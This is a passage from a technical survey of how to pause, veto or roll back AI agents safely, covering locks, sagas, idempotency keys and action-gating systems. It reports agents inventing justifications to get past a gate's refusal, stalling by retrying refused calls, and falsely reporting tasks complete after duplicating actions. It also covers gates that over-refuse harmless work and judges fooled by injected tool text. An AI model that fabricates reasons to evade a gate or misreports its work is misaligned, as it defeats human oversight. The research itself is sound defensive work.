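Whoever takes over a resource needs to know whether the previous holder finished with it. POSIX, a standard for operating systems, provides "robust" locks for this purpose. If a program terminates while holding one, the next program to request it gets the lock instead of waiting forever, along with a warning that the data may be damaged. That program must repair the data and mark them as consistent before releasing the lock. Otherwise, no program can acquire that lock again.

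A lock service for agents could work the same way by recording whether each lease was released or expired. The next holder can use the stopped agent's own records to work out where to look. If the agent made a note before and after each step, the next holder may find a note confirming that the $20,000 was taken out of the "available" column but none confirming that it was added to the other one. It should then check the columns themselves, because the agent may have stopped after adding the money but before noting it.

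Actions outside the company are harder to check. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a platform that records an action before sending it. If a crash leaves the action unconfirmed, the platform marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't send the action again. It can request a receipt from the outside service, if the service supports that, and flag the task as needing attention. In the purchasing example, this would keep the next agent from ordering another 200 heaters because nobody had recorded the supplier's reply. The company would still have to decide whether to complete or cancel the first order.

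The warning should also distinguish a paused holder from a dead one. A paused agent may resume with a plan based on old data, and the token check protects only the stores that perform it. When the agent resumes, the platform should tell it that it has lost the lease and must read everything again.

### Designs in which a halted agent blocks nobody

Some algorithms avoid locks. An algorithm is lock-free if at least one running participant always completes an operation in a finite number of steps, no matter how many others have halted. It is wait-free if every participant that keeps running completes its own operations in a finite number of steps. These algorithms usually rely on compare-and-swap, an instruction that changes a value only if it still matches what the program last read.

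The equivalent for agents is a version check. An agent reads version 12 of a file, works on it without a lock, and saves the result only if the file is still at version 12. If somebody else has changed the file, the agent starts again. Pausing the agent while it works doesn't block anyone else.

A processor loses almost no time by starting again, but an agent can lose minutes of work. Suppose other agents change a file at random times, every two minutes on average, and one agent needs five minutes to prepare its own change. Each attempt has about an 8% chance of finishing undisturbed, so the agent will need about twelve attempts on average, or an hour. The method is still lock-free because the group keeps making progress, but the slow agent may starve.

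Lyu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on the ten workloads where locking had barely beaten running the agents one at a time. Agents abandoned their work an average of 0.95 times per trial. They took longer than they would have one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for. Khan tested a comparable method with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added only about 8% to token use on one workload, while locks multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues designed their tasks to conflict.

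When one agent changes something that another has read, Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies the second agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. The system neither locks nor restarts agents. The table shows their results for the example in which one agent repairs faulty services while another copies a service's settings.

| Method | Time in seconds | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
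| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Yes |
| Both at once without coordination | 31.8 | No |
| Locks | 53.1 | Yes |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 | Yes |
| Notification | 32.8 | Yes |

Across all ten workloads, notification was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its task.

Notification alone could cause livelock, with two agents endlessly revising their work in response to each other. Lyu and colleagues prevent this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. However, the ranking also means that an agent can't take an irreversible action, such as a payment, until every agent ranked before it has finished. Lyu and colleagues did not test pauses, but under this rule, pausing the first agent would hold up every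 later agent's payments. A builder who used the system would need a way to remove a paused agent from the ranking.

Agents can also work on separate copies and merge the results later, so a paused agent holds up only those that need its finished work. *Position* cites a test of coding agents in which groups with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for groups that shared one copy and 57.2% for a single agent. Agents still need a lease for shared things that can't be copied, such as a warehouse aisle or a project's last $20,000.

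## Finishing or undoing half-done work

If someone stops the purchasing agent between ordering and paying, a lease can free the budget, but the supplier still has an unpaid order for 200 heaters. Stopping the agent before the order would leave nothing to repair, and stopping it after the payment would at least get the company its heaters. A stop between two steps can be worse than a stop before or after both, because the first step is only useful if the second follows.

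After such a stop, the company has to finish the purchase or undo the order. Database designers first tried to avoid the halfway state by making all the steps take effect together.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit is the classical protocol for ensuring that changes to several databases either all happen or none do. A program called the coordinator collects votes from the participants, which hold the data. For example, an agent could be the coordinator for a booking, with an airline and a hotel as the participants.

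1. The coordinator asks both participants to prepare.
2. Each participant checks that it can do its part. If it can, it locks the seat or room, saves what it needs to complete or cancel the booking later, and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
3. If both votes are yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit. If either vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it records a decision to abort.
4. The coordinator sends the decision to both participants, which carry it out, release their locks and confirm that they have finished.

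A participant that hasn't voted can still back out, but one that has voted yes must wait for the decision. Suppose someone pauses the coordinator just after the hotel votes yes. The hotel can't cancel, because the coordinator may already have told the airline to commit, and it can't confirm, because the airline may have voted no. The hotel can ask the airline, which settles the matter if the airline has voted no or has received the decision. But if both have voted yes and neither has received a decision, they can't tell whether the coordinator decided to commit or decided to abort because the airline's vote arrived too late. The seat and the room then stay locked until the coordinator resumes.

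A lease would not solve this, because by voting yes the hotel promises to hold the room for as long as the decision takes. If the lock expired, the hotel could sell the room to someone else and then receive an instruction to commit a minute later.

One remedy is to use several coordinators. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a protocol with 2*F* + 1 coordinators that makes progress as long as *F* + 1 of them are working. With *F* = 1, any two of the three are enough, and *F* = 0 gives ordinary two-phase commit. The protocol needs more messages than two-phase commit but can be just as quick when nothing fails. Another remedy, described in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), is to add a third phase between the vote and the final decision, so that a crashed participant doesn't hold up the coordinator's answer to its client.

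Extra coordinators protect against crashes, but a reviewer who pauses a misbehaving agent would probably pause every copy of it, including any serving as extra coordinators. It is safer to make the platform the coordinator and let the agent only propose the bookings. Pausing the agent then leaves the coordinator running, so the participants still get their decision.

Two-phase commit also requires every participant to support the prepare step, and most of the services that agents use don't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers offer no such protocol, and that software built on top of them can't add it.

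### Sagas and compensation

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to run long jobs without long locks. A long transaction can hold database resources while shorter, more common ones wait. A saga splits the long job into a sequence of short transactions, each of which takes effect and releases its locks before the next begins, so other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or it runs compensations for those that did. A compensation is a further action that offsets the effect of a completed step, such as refunding a payment.

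If a job stops after its third step, the system compensates the third, then the second, then the first, because later steps may rely on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a hotel and then an airport transfer to it should cancel the transfer first, while the hotel booking still shows the car's destination.

A saga paused between steps holds no locks, so it blocks far fewer dependents than a paused two-phase commit, but everyone can see its partial results. Compensation also doesn't erase the original action. For example, a customer who gets a refund was still charged.

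### Booking a trip in the right order

How much a stop costs depends heavily on the order of the steps. Suppose an agent books a business trip on these terms.

| Step | Price | Lost on cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Rental car | $200 | Nothing |
| Hotel | $500 | $50 |
| Conference ticket | $300 | $150 |
| Flight | $700 | $700 |
| Email telling a client to expect a visit | Nothing | Nobody can unsend it |

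An agent might reasonably buy the flight first, because fares rise, and then email the client before booking the conference, the hotel and the car. The next table compares that plan with one that follows the order in the table above. For each step, it shows what remains if a veto ends the trip just after that step and the agent cancels everything it can.

| The veto lands after | Flight first | Flight fourth |
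|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $700 lost | Nothing lost |
| Step 2 | $700 lost, and the client expects a visit | $50 lost |
| Step 3 | $850 lost, and the client expects a visit | $200 lost |
| Step 4 | $900 lost, and the client expects a visit | $900 lost |
| Step 5 | Nothing half done | Nothing half done |

If the veto is equally likely to come after any of the first four steps, the average loss is $787.50 when the agent buys the flight first and $287.50 when it buys the flight fourth. Buying the flight fourth is better still if the reviewer lets the agent finish after that purchase, because only the email remains. Sending it costs nothing, whereas undoing the completed steps costs $900.

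Before the agent books the flight, it can undo its work at little cost. Afterwards, undoing it is expensive, so every remaining step must be one that is sure to succeed eventually. Sending the email meets this requirement because the agent can keep trying until the mail server accepts it, but booking a hotel does not, because the hotel may be full every time. The agent should therefore do the reversible steps first and the irreversible step as late as possible, followed only by steps it can retry until they succeed.

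Among the reversible steps, the agent should usually start with those that lose the least if cancelled. But it should also take steps that are likely to fail early, before there is much to undo. Suppose the reviewer refuses 20% of conference tickets and only 2% of hotels. If the agent books the hotel first, it loses the $50 hotel fee when the reviewer accepts the hotel and refuses the ticket, an average of $9.80 per trip. If it books the ticket first, it loses the $150 ticket fee when the reviewer accepts the ticket and refuses the hotel, which is much rarer and averages $2.40 per trip. The ticket should therefore go first, even though it costs three times as much to cancel.

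For the same reason, the agent should probably ask for approval just before it books the flight. By then the reviewer can see the full plan with confirmed prices, and a refusal costs at most $200. If the agent asked before the first step, a refusal would be free, but the reviewer would be approving the trip without knowing whether a hotel was available.

Leaving the flight until fourth is also risky, since the last seat may go while the agent is booking the car. If the airline lets customers hold a seat for a day at no charge, the agent can place the hold first and pay for the seat fourth. This splits one irreversible step into a reversible hold and a later confirmation. The confirmation can still fail if the hold expires during a review, so the reviewer needs to know the deadline.

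### Holding actions back until the decision

Platforms can also reduce the damage from a badly timed stop by delaying some of the agent's actions. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and whether the platform can delay them. It carries out a reversible action such as a hotel reservation at once, so the agent gets a real confirmation it can use in planning. It holds an irreversible action such as an email in a queue, and the agent gets only a notice that the action is waiting.

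Once every step has finished, Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. It then releases the email and treats the reservations as final. If the job fails or someone vetoes it before then, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the queue with a job that contained an email. They cancelled the job 500 times, for five different reasons, including a veto just before the end. The table shows how many of the unwanted emails were still sent.

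| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Going back to a saved checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not stop the unwanted ones by blocking everything. Two older methods also let no unwanted emails through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result for the wrong label shows that the outcome depends heavily on whoever classifies the actions.

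A second test ran GPT-4.1, an older model, on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop. The researchers made tool calls fail 30% of the time and counted the tasks that finished correctly with nothing left over. Atomix completed 17 this way and checkpoint replay 16, effectively a tie. The other six methods, including compensation alone, completed at most two each. Real tools fail much less often, so the gap would be smaller in normal use.

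Atomix can itself cause stalls because it waits for earlier work on the same resource. An agent that hangs can hold up later jobs until a time limit runs out, and a paused agent would presumably do the same, so builders need to allow for reviews when setting that limit. There is also no good order for two irreversible actions that can both fail. Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it stops and records which one was completed.

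*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back more of an agent's work. It makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy of the workspace and places every outside action in an outbox. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole job before applying the file changes or carrying out the outside actions. This catches problems that no single step reveals. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the message may give away the key.

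They built 45 workflows that each contained a risk of this sort. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is evidence that the rules work as intended, but little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks that nobody foresaw.

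Cordon's figures for undoing work are more useful to someone building a way to stop an agent. In 15 trials, the system undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and always passed a check that work could resume. Restoring the files with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences and never passed the check. Adding a command that deletes leftover files let Git pass in 12 of 15 trials.

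Holding actions back raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every request in the test was approved. When risky requests were rejected, tasks took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

The drawback is that the agent gets no replies from the outside world until the job is over. While the hotel request sits in an outbox, the agent can't find out whether a room is available. A builder could split the trip into several jobs, but each would take effect separately, and the company would again need compensating actions.

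### Undoing a job from a log

Neither approach helps if the agent has already acted. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds error recovery to existing agents by recording every tool call in a permanent log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and runs a compensating action to undo each completed call.

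To undo an agent's actions, RAC needs a list of which tools reverse which. The agent's developer can supply the pairs, or the tool's developer can include them in the tool's description. If neither does, RAC uses a language model to infer them. Ordinary software then controls the undoing, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of what it did.

On customer-service tasks for an airline, RAC succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without it. For a telecom company, the figures were 99% and 45%. SagaLLM, an earlier system that has a language model plan the whole job and its compensations in advance, did about as well as RAC on these tasks. It did worse when something happened that the plan didn't cover. In one run without spending limits, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Perera and colleagues had to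 repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might have done better.

In the test most like a veto, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cleaned up correctly in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and agents without either system in none. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, did not solve the problem, as every method failed all three runs. With so few runs, the differences may be due to chance.

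RAC has three weaknesses that matter for interventions:

- If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool changed nothing.
- If a compensation fails, RAC only reports the failure.
- It undoes the whole job, even when undoing one step would be enough.

A gate could also set off the wrong response if it reports a veto as an ordinary error, because RAC may then try the refused action again or look for a different tool that achieves the same thing. A builder who combines RAC with a gate should mark vetoes so that RAC skips both steps and undoes the job.

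The three systems would leave the company in different positions after a badly timed veto. In the table's scenario, the agent follows the flight-first plan, a reviewer vetoes the trip after the third step, and the builder has labelled the flight and the email as irreversible.

| System | What has actually happened | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | The agent has bought the conference ticket, and the flight and email are waiting | $150 |
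| Cordon | Nothing, because all three actions are in the outbox | Nothing |
| RAC | The agent has bought the flight and the ticket and sent the email | $850, and the client expects a visit |

Delaying the flight booking might mean paying a higher fare or losing the seat, so Atomix and Cordon are not always cheaper. RAC has the advantage that a company can add it without delaying the agent.

### When nobody knows whether a call took effect

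All these systems depend on knowing which actions took place, and a stop, like a network timeout, can make that uncertain. If someone shuts down an agent while the hotel is processing its request, the log shows a request with no reply. The booking may have failed, may still be going through, or may be complete.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result instead of acting again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) sets out how many bookings result from each choice when a search finds no booking.

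| The agent's choice | The first request failed | It is still going through | It is complete but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report that the job is finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. An agent that retries without either is relying on luck, even if the retry causes no harm.

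Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it often prevents duplicates, but it is much less reliable while the first request is still being processed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and ticketing. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before acting again. When the first request was still being processed, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

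Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out the request taking effect twice. If an agent always completes the job within some time *T* when the first request has failed, it must send the request again before *T*. Now suppose the first request is only delayed and will arrive after *T*, too late for any search to have found it. The agent observes exactly the same things up to *T* as it would if the request had failed, so it sends the request again, and both take effect.

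Waiting works if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. In Li's tests, when requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every request, 94% of runs gave the right result and the average run took a minute and a half.

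Across all the faults, offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 late requests that agents retried with the original key led to a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a reviewer can't rely on the agent's own account.

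Liu and colleagues found that small changes in wording can also lead an agent to choose the wrong key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the right key and an invalid one. When they described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", the model used the right key in 39 decisions out of 40. The number fell to 10 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. A builder can avoid the problem by having the platform choose the key and attach it.

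Keys also expire. The service that Liu and colleagues simulated guaranteed them for 24 hours. If a reviewer pauses an agent on Friday and resumes it on Monday, a retry that was safe before the pause may create a second booking. The platform should therefore settle any uncertain request while its key is still valid, even if the rest of the job stays paused.

An agent that stops whenever something is uncertain avoids duplicates but leaves a lot undone. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five recovery methods in 37 simulated cases. The methods could check, wait, retry, compensate or hand the case to a person, and a shared safety check blocked any action that might cause a duplicate. Stopping immediately produced a confirmed safe result in only two cases, neither of which needed further work. The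 other four methods each did so in 28 cases. One of those four planned several steps ahead and used about 70 times as much computing time as simple rules, but it didn't complete any more cases.

The researchers then gave the planner's advice to two small language models. With the advice, the models completed 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. Since simple rules had matched the planner on their own, a builder should probably start with rules and use the language model for cases the rules don't cover. The study assumed that the recovery software knew every way each service might respond, but a real company wouldn't know them all.

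### Letting compensations through

Some effects can't be undone even with a complete log and reliable keys. The company can send the client a correction, but the client may already have moved another meeting to make room for the visit. Reversible actions have the same problem once others rely on them. Atomix carries out hotel reservations before the job is final, so a colleague may see the reservation and book a dinner nearby, which stays booked if the hotel is cancelled. Zhu, Chen and colleagues prevent some of these cases by refusing to undo a step while another step that depends on it is in place or pending. This works only for steps the platform has recorded, which is another reason to log what each agent reads.

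Compensations can also fail. The hotel's cancellation service may be down, or the request may time out, leaving the platform unsure whether the booking was cancelled. The platform should treat a compensation like any other action, with its own key and a limited number of retries, and hand the case to a person if those fail. Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest that such a handover list what has happened, what is uncertain, what remains to be done and which actions are still allowed. The list should include deadlines, since a long pause can make a reversible step irreversible. For example, a hotel that charges $50 to cancel today may charge the full price tomorrow.

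The easiest failure for a builder to prevent is a stop that also blocks the compensations. Stopping an agent often means refusing everything it sends or withdrawing its passwords, which blocks cancellations as well as purchases. In the trip with the flight fourth, a veto after the third step costs $200 if the cancellations go through. If they don't, the company pays $1,000 for a car, a hotel and a conference ticket that nobody will use. It would also have paid $1,000 by that point with the flight first, so careful ordering saves no money if the stop blocks cancellations.

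An intervention must therefore let compensations through. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback as one of six ways to intervene, along with others such as pausing an agent or narrowing its permissions. Making rollback a separate choice is sensible because a reviewer who pauses an agent to ask a question may not want to undo its work yet.

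Letting a blocked agent take any action labelled a compensation would be dangerous, because it could cancel someone else's bookings or send a refund to the wrong account. The exception should cover only actions that the platform recorded in advance. For example, before the agent books a hotel, the platform would save the matching cancellation. After the hotel replied, the platform would add the booking number and the card that should receive the refund. A reviewer who approved the booking would also be approving that one cancellation.

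As with releasing locks, the platform should carry out the compensation itself, with its own credentials, so that nobody has to restart the stopped agent. The reviewer will sometimes want to block a compensation too, for example if deleting a file would destroy evidence of what went wrong. Blocking it should require a separate decision, and the screen should show the reviewer the consequences of leaving the work half done.

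## Refusing an action without leaving the agent stuck

A company can often avoid the cost of undoing half-done work if the agent finds a permitted way to finish. A veto leaves the agent running so that it can look for one. But many gates return only a refusal, and an agent built on a language model may then keep trying actions that the gate will never allow.

### What agents do after a bare refusal

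*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compared several gates on tasks governed by written company rules. In one task, a user asked for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The rules allowed business class on such a short flight only for an urgent business need, and the user had not mentioned one, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec, a gate that enforces fixed rules, refused the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative. Five runs ended with no flight booked, although the agent only had to change the travel class.

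Anand and colleagues use the term "stalling" for when an agent repeats a refused call, or tries other calls that the gate also refuses, until it reaches its limit on calls. In one run, a gate called DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because the judge wrongly treated the user's confirmation as required before any action. The judge had no record of its earlier refusals, so the agent and the gate ended up in a livelock, with the judge returning the same explanation while the agent rotated through the same three lookups.

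Agents also invent reasons to get past a refusal. In the flight task, the booking tool itself rejected business class and returned a message that an urgent need was required. Agents running without a gate often made one up. DynaGuard's judge rejected the invented reason in 10 runs and accepted it in 2.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to explain a refusal. Their gate checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks with two versions of the refusal message. One stated only that the call had not gone ahead, while the other named the broken rule and added a hint.

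| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Refused calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later went through properly | – | 34 | 48 |

The drop in completed tasks with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drop with hints could be, and so could the difference between the two kinds of refusal. The evidence that hints reduce pointless repetition is stronger. Even with hints, more than 90% of the refused actions never went through, but the rules prohibited some of them entirely, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

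### When one refusal closes off the rest

In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents authority to read records but not to change anything. The medical tasks began with registering a patient, which the gate refused. Most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. The gate stopped 36,511 calls in ordinary medical tasks, more than twice as many as in the ordinary tasks of the other six fields combined. With the gate, agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they had completed without it. Half of these were medical tasks in which the gate had refused the registration.

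The gate was applying its rules, but the agents could start tasks that the rules would never let them finish. Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham studied this problem in the 1980s in their theory of supervisory control. Their supervisor observes a system's events and can disable some of them, but can't make any happen. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis* gives a current definition, dividing actions into controllable ones, which the supervisor may disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it must always permit. For example, a payment that passes through a gate is controllable, while a supplier's decision to ship is uncontrollable.

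The designer marks some states as finished. A supervisor is nonblocking if, whatever has happened so far, some permitted continuation still leads to a finished state. Let *L* be the set of event sequences that can happen under the supervisor, and *M* the set of those that end in a finished state. The condition, which *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) extends to systems under attack, is

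*L* = pre(*M*)

where pre(*M*) contains every opening stretch of every sequence in *M*, including the complete sequences.

Suppose the company forbids payments to suppliers it has not vetted. The purchase has five states.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 1. Nothing ordered | The agent orders from a vetted supplier (state 2) or from a new one (state 3) |
| 2. Ordered from the vetted supplier | The agent pays (state 5) |
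| 3. Ordered from the new supplier | The agent cancels (state 1), or the supplier ships (state 4) |
| 4. The new supplier has shipped | The agent pays (state 5) |
| 5. Paid | Nothing, because the purchase is finished |

The obvious gate refuses the payment in state 4. This enforces the rule perfectly but leaves the agent stuck, because it can't cancel an order that has shipped and isn't allowed to pay for it.

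To repair the gate, the builder works backwards from state 5. The agent can get there from state 2 by paying, from state 1 by ordering from the vetted supplier and then paying, and from state 3 by cancelling and starting again. It can't get there from state 4, so the gate must keep the purchase out of that state. The gate can't stop the new supplier from shipping, which moves the purchase from state 3 to state 4, so it must keep the purchase out of state 3 too by refusing the order to that supplier. The purchase can then only be in states 1, 2 or 5, and the agent can finish from any of them.

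The repaired gate refuses an order that breaks no rule by itself, so its explanation has to mention the payment that would follow. If the supplier shipped only after the agent confirmed the order, the gate could allow the order and refuse the confirmation, which would restrict the agent less. The company could also add a way out of state 4, such as returning the heaters as a compensating action. In the medical tasks, everything else depended on the registration, so the sensible choices were to permit it or decline the task at the start.

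Researchers have begun to apply this theory to language models. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a supervisor that sits between an agent's reasoning and its actions. It uses Petri nets, a kind of diagram for systems in which several things can happen at once.

A nonblocking gate guarantees only that a way to finish exists. The agent may never take it.

### A gate that marks the way forward

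Anand and colleagues built MENTOR to guide agents as well as stop them. They prepare the gate once for each set of written rules:

1. Language models translate the rules into formulas about the order of events over time, and test the formulas on sample runs.
2. Software turns the formulas into a game on a graph. The agent chooses each call, and the environment chooses its result.
3. At each point in the game, the software marks the unsafe calls, which break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable, and the progressing calls, which help to fulfil a duty.

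While the agent works, MENTOR refuses unsafe calls and suggests a call that would help. It lets the agent make any safe call, even one that achieves nothing, but adds a reminder of what remains to do. A call is safe only if the agent can still complete the task within the rules afterwards. This requirement is close to the nonblocking condition, with the results of calls treated as the uncontrollable events.

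In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight shorter than 500 kilometres. An agent that checked the distance and then stopped would satisfy both rules. Another formula therefore requires the agent to make a successful booking, and MENTOR does not let the agent end the task until it has done so.

That duty can also leave the agent stuck. If every seat is taken, no booking will succeed, and a failed attempt does not cancel the duty. The rules must therefore include conditions for giving up. As a further protection, MENTOR let agents end a task after 25 calls in the main tests, even if they had not fulfilled all their duties.

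A separate check covers details such as the travel class. In the business-class task, MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy, so the agent didn't need to invent an excuse. One agent invented one anyway, and MENTOR refused the booking because only the user's request could establish an urgent need.

The researchers tested MENTOR in eight domains. For six of them, they report how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. The table gives the results for two small commercial models in four of those six domains.

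| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch, a synthetic domain | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Online shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are five to eight percentage points, so the smaller gains could be chance. In the other two domains, the small model Llama 3.1 rose from zero to 76% in banking and 85% in healthcare. The stronger Qwen3.6 gained less, going from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare.

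Anand and colleagues report the last two domains separately because the benchmark's scoring program does not check the details of calls. In one of these domains, patient intake, Qwen3 ran without a gate, and 68% of the runs scored as successes included a registration that contradicted what the agent had looked up. A company that scores its agents only on final results could miss the same fault.

Comparing MENTOR with AgentSpec gives some idea of how much guidance matters, because the researchers used the same translation process to write both systems' rules. In company operations, Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of single attempts without a gate, 71% with AgentSpec and 80% with MENTOR. Qwen3.6 succeeded in 84% with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR, a difference that could be due to chance. Guidance may matter less for models that can find another route by themselves. DynaGuard cut Qwen3's success rate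 to 34%, so an agent with an unreliable gate can complete less work properly than one with no gate.

Advice also fails if the agent ignores it, as Llama 3.1 often did by repeating refused calls. If the builder can adjust the model's word probabilities, MENTOR can set to zero the probability of any word that leads only to unsafe calls. It also raises the probability of calls that make progress, and raises it more the longer the agent puts them off. This lifted Llama's results in the four domains in the table from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

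MENTOR's main weakness is that the rules are translated into formulas with no guarantee that the formulas capture what the rules mean. Weaker translation models often produced much worse gates. A wrong formula could make the gate refuse the right step and recommend a wrong one, so a person should review the formulas before the gate is used.

Sankar and colleagues tried a more cautious way to generate suggestions. Their program takes a refused call, searches for a small change and proves that the rules would allow the result. Changing the call's details could have fixed 252 of the 1,613 recorded refusals, and the program found a proven fix for 88 of those. Most of these fixes sent a refund to the original payment method. The program usually took about two milliseconds.

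The agents never received these fixes, so their effect is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that find such a fix may also be better at the rest of the task.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026) treats a refused action as having no outside effect in *What Can Be Enforced?*, so refusing always counts as safe under a safety rule. Ray notes that this ignores delays, retries and changes in what the agent does next.

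Ray proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible step can enforce only safety rules, if it must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that would have followed the rule. The same limit applies to the monitors Schneider studied.

One rule that fails is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it refuses the payment, it may block an agent that would have obtained one. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is broken and the money has already been sent.

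A platform that can queue the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment. A builder could instead forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. A gate can enforce that, but one lost confirmation would then block every later payment, so the builder would need a way to clear the block.

Many rules also depend on judgments that a gate can get wrong, such as whether an email contains private information. The gate may refuse a harmless action (a false block) or allow a harmful one (a miss). For each miss rate, the information available to the gate limits how low its false-block rate can go, and these limits form a frontier. A gate reaches the frontier if it ranks actions by how much more likely the information would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless, and refuses those above a cut-off.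 Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Better information can improve both rates. Ray gave judges pairs of identical actions, one prompted by the user and the other by untrusted text from a tool. Judges that weren't told the source of the instruction could do no better than 50% at picking out the unauthorised action. When told the source, a judge using a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7%, but one using a 3-billion-parameter model scored only 56.1%.

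A judge that rarely misses harmful instructions may refuse many harmless ones. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions. When Ray set the cut-off for Gemma-2-9B to keep misses below 10%, the judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but refused 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% target, every judge had to refuse everything, partly because each calibration used only about 17 harmful examples, too few to support such a strict limit.

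Retries make misses more likely. If a gate misses a fraction *β* of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*n*

If a gate misses 5% of harmful proposals and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14% for three proposals and 92% for fifty. Repeating exactly the same call may not help the agent if the gate always gives the same answer, but each new wording or invented reason may give it another chance. Limiting retries therefore improves safety as well as saving time.

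### Why the gate and the agent need testing together

A company might record what an agent does without a gate and work out which of its actions the gate would have refused. Ray proves that this method can't, in general, predict how the agent and the gate will behave together.

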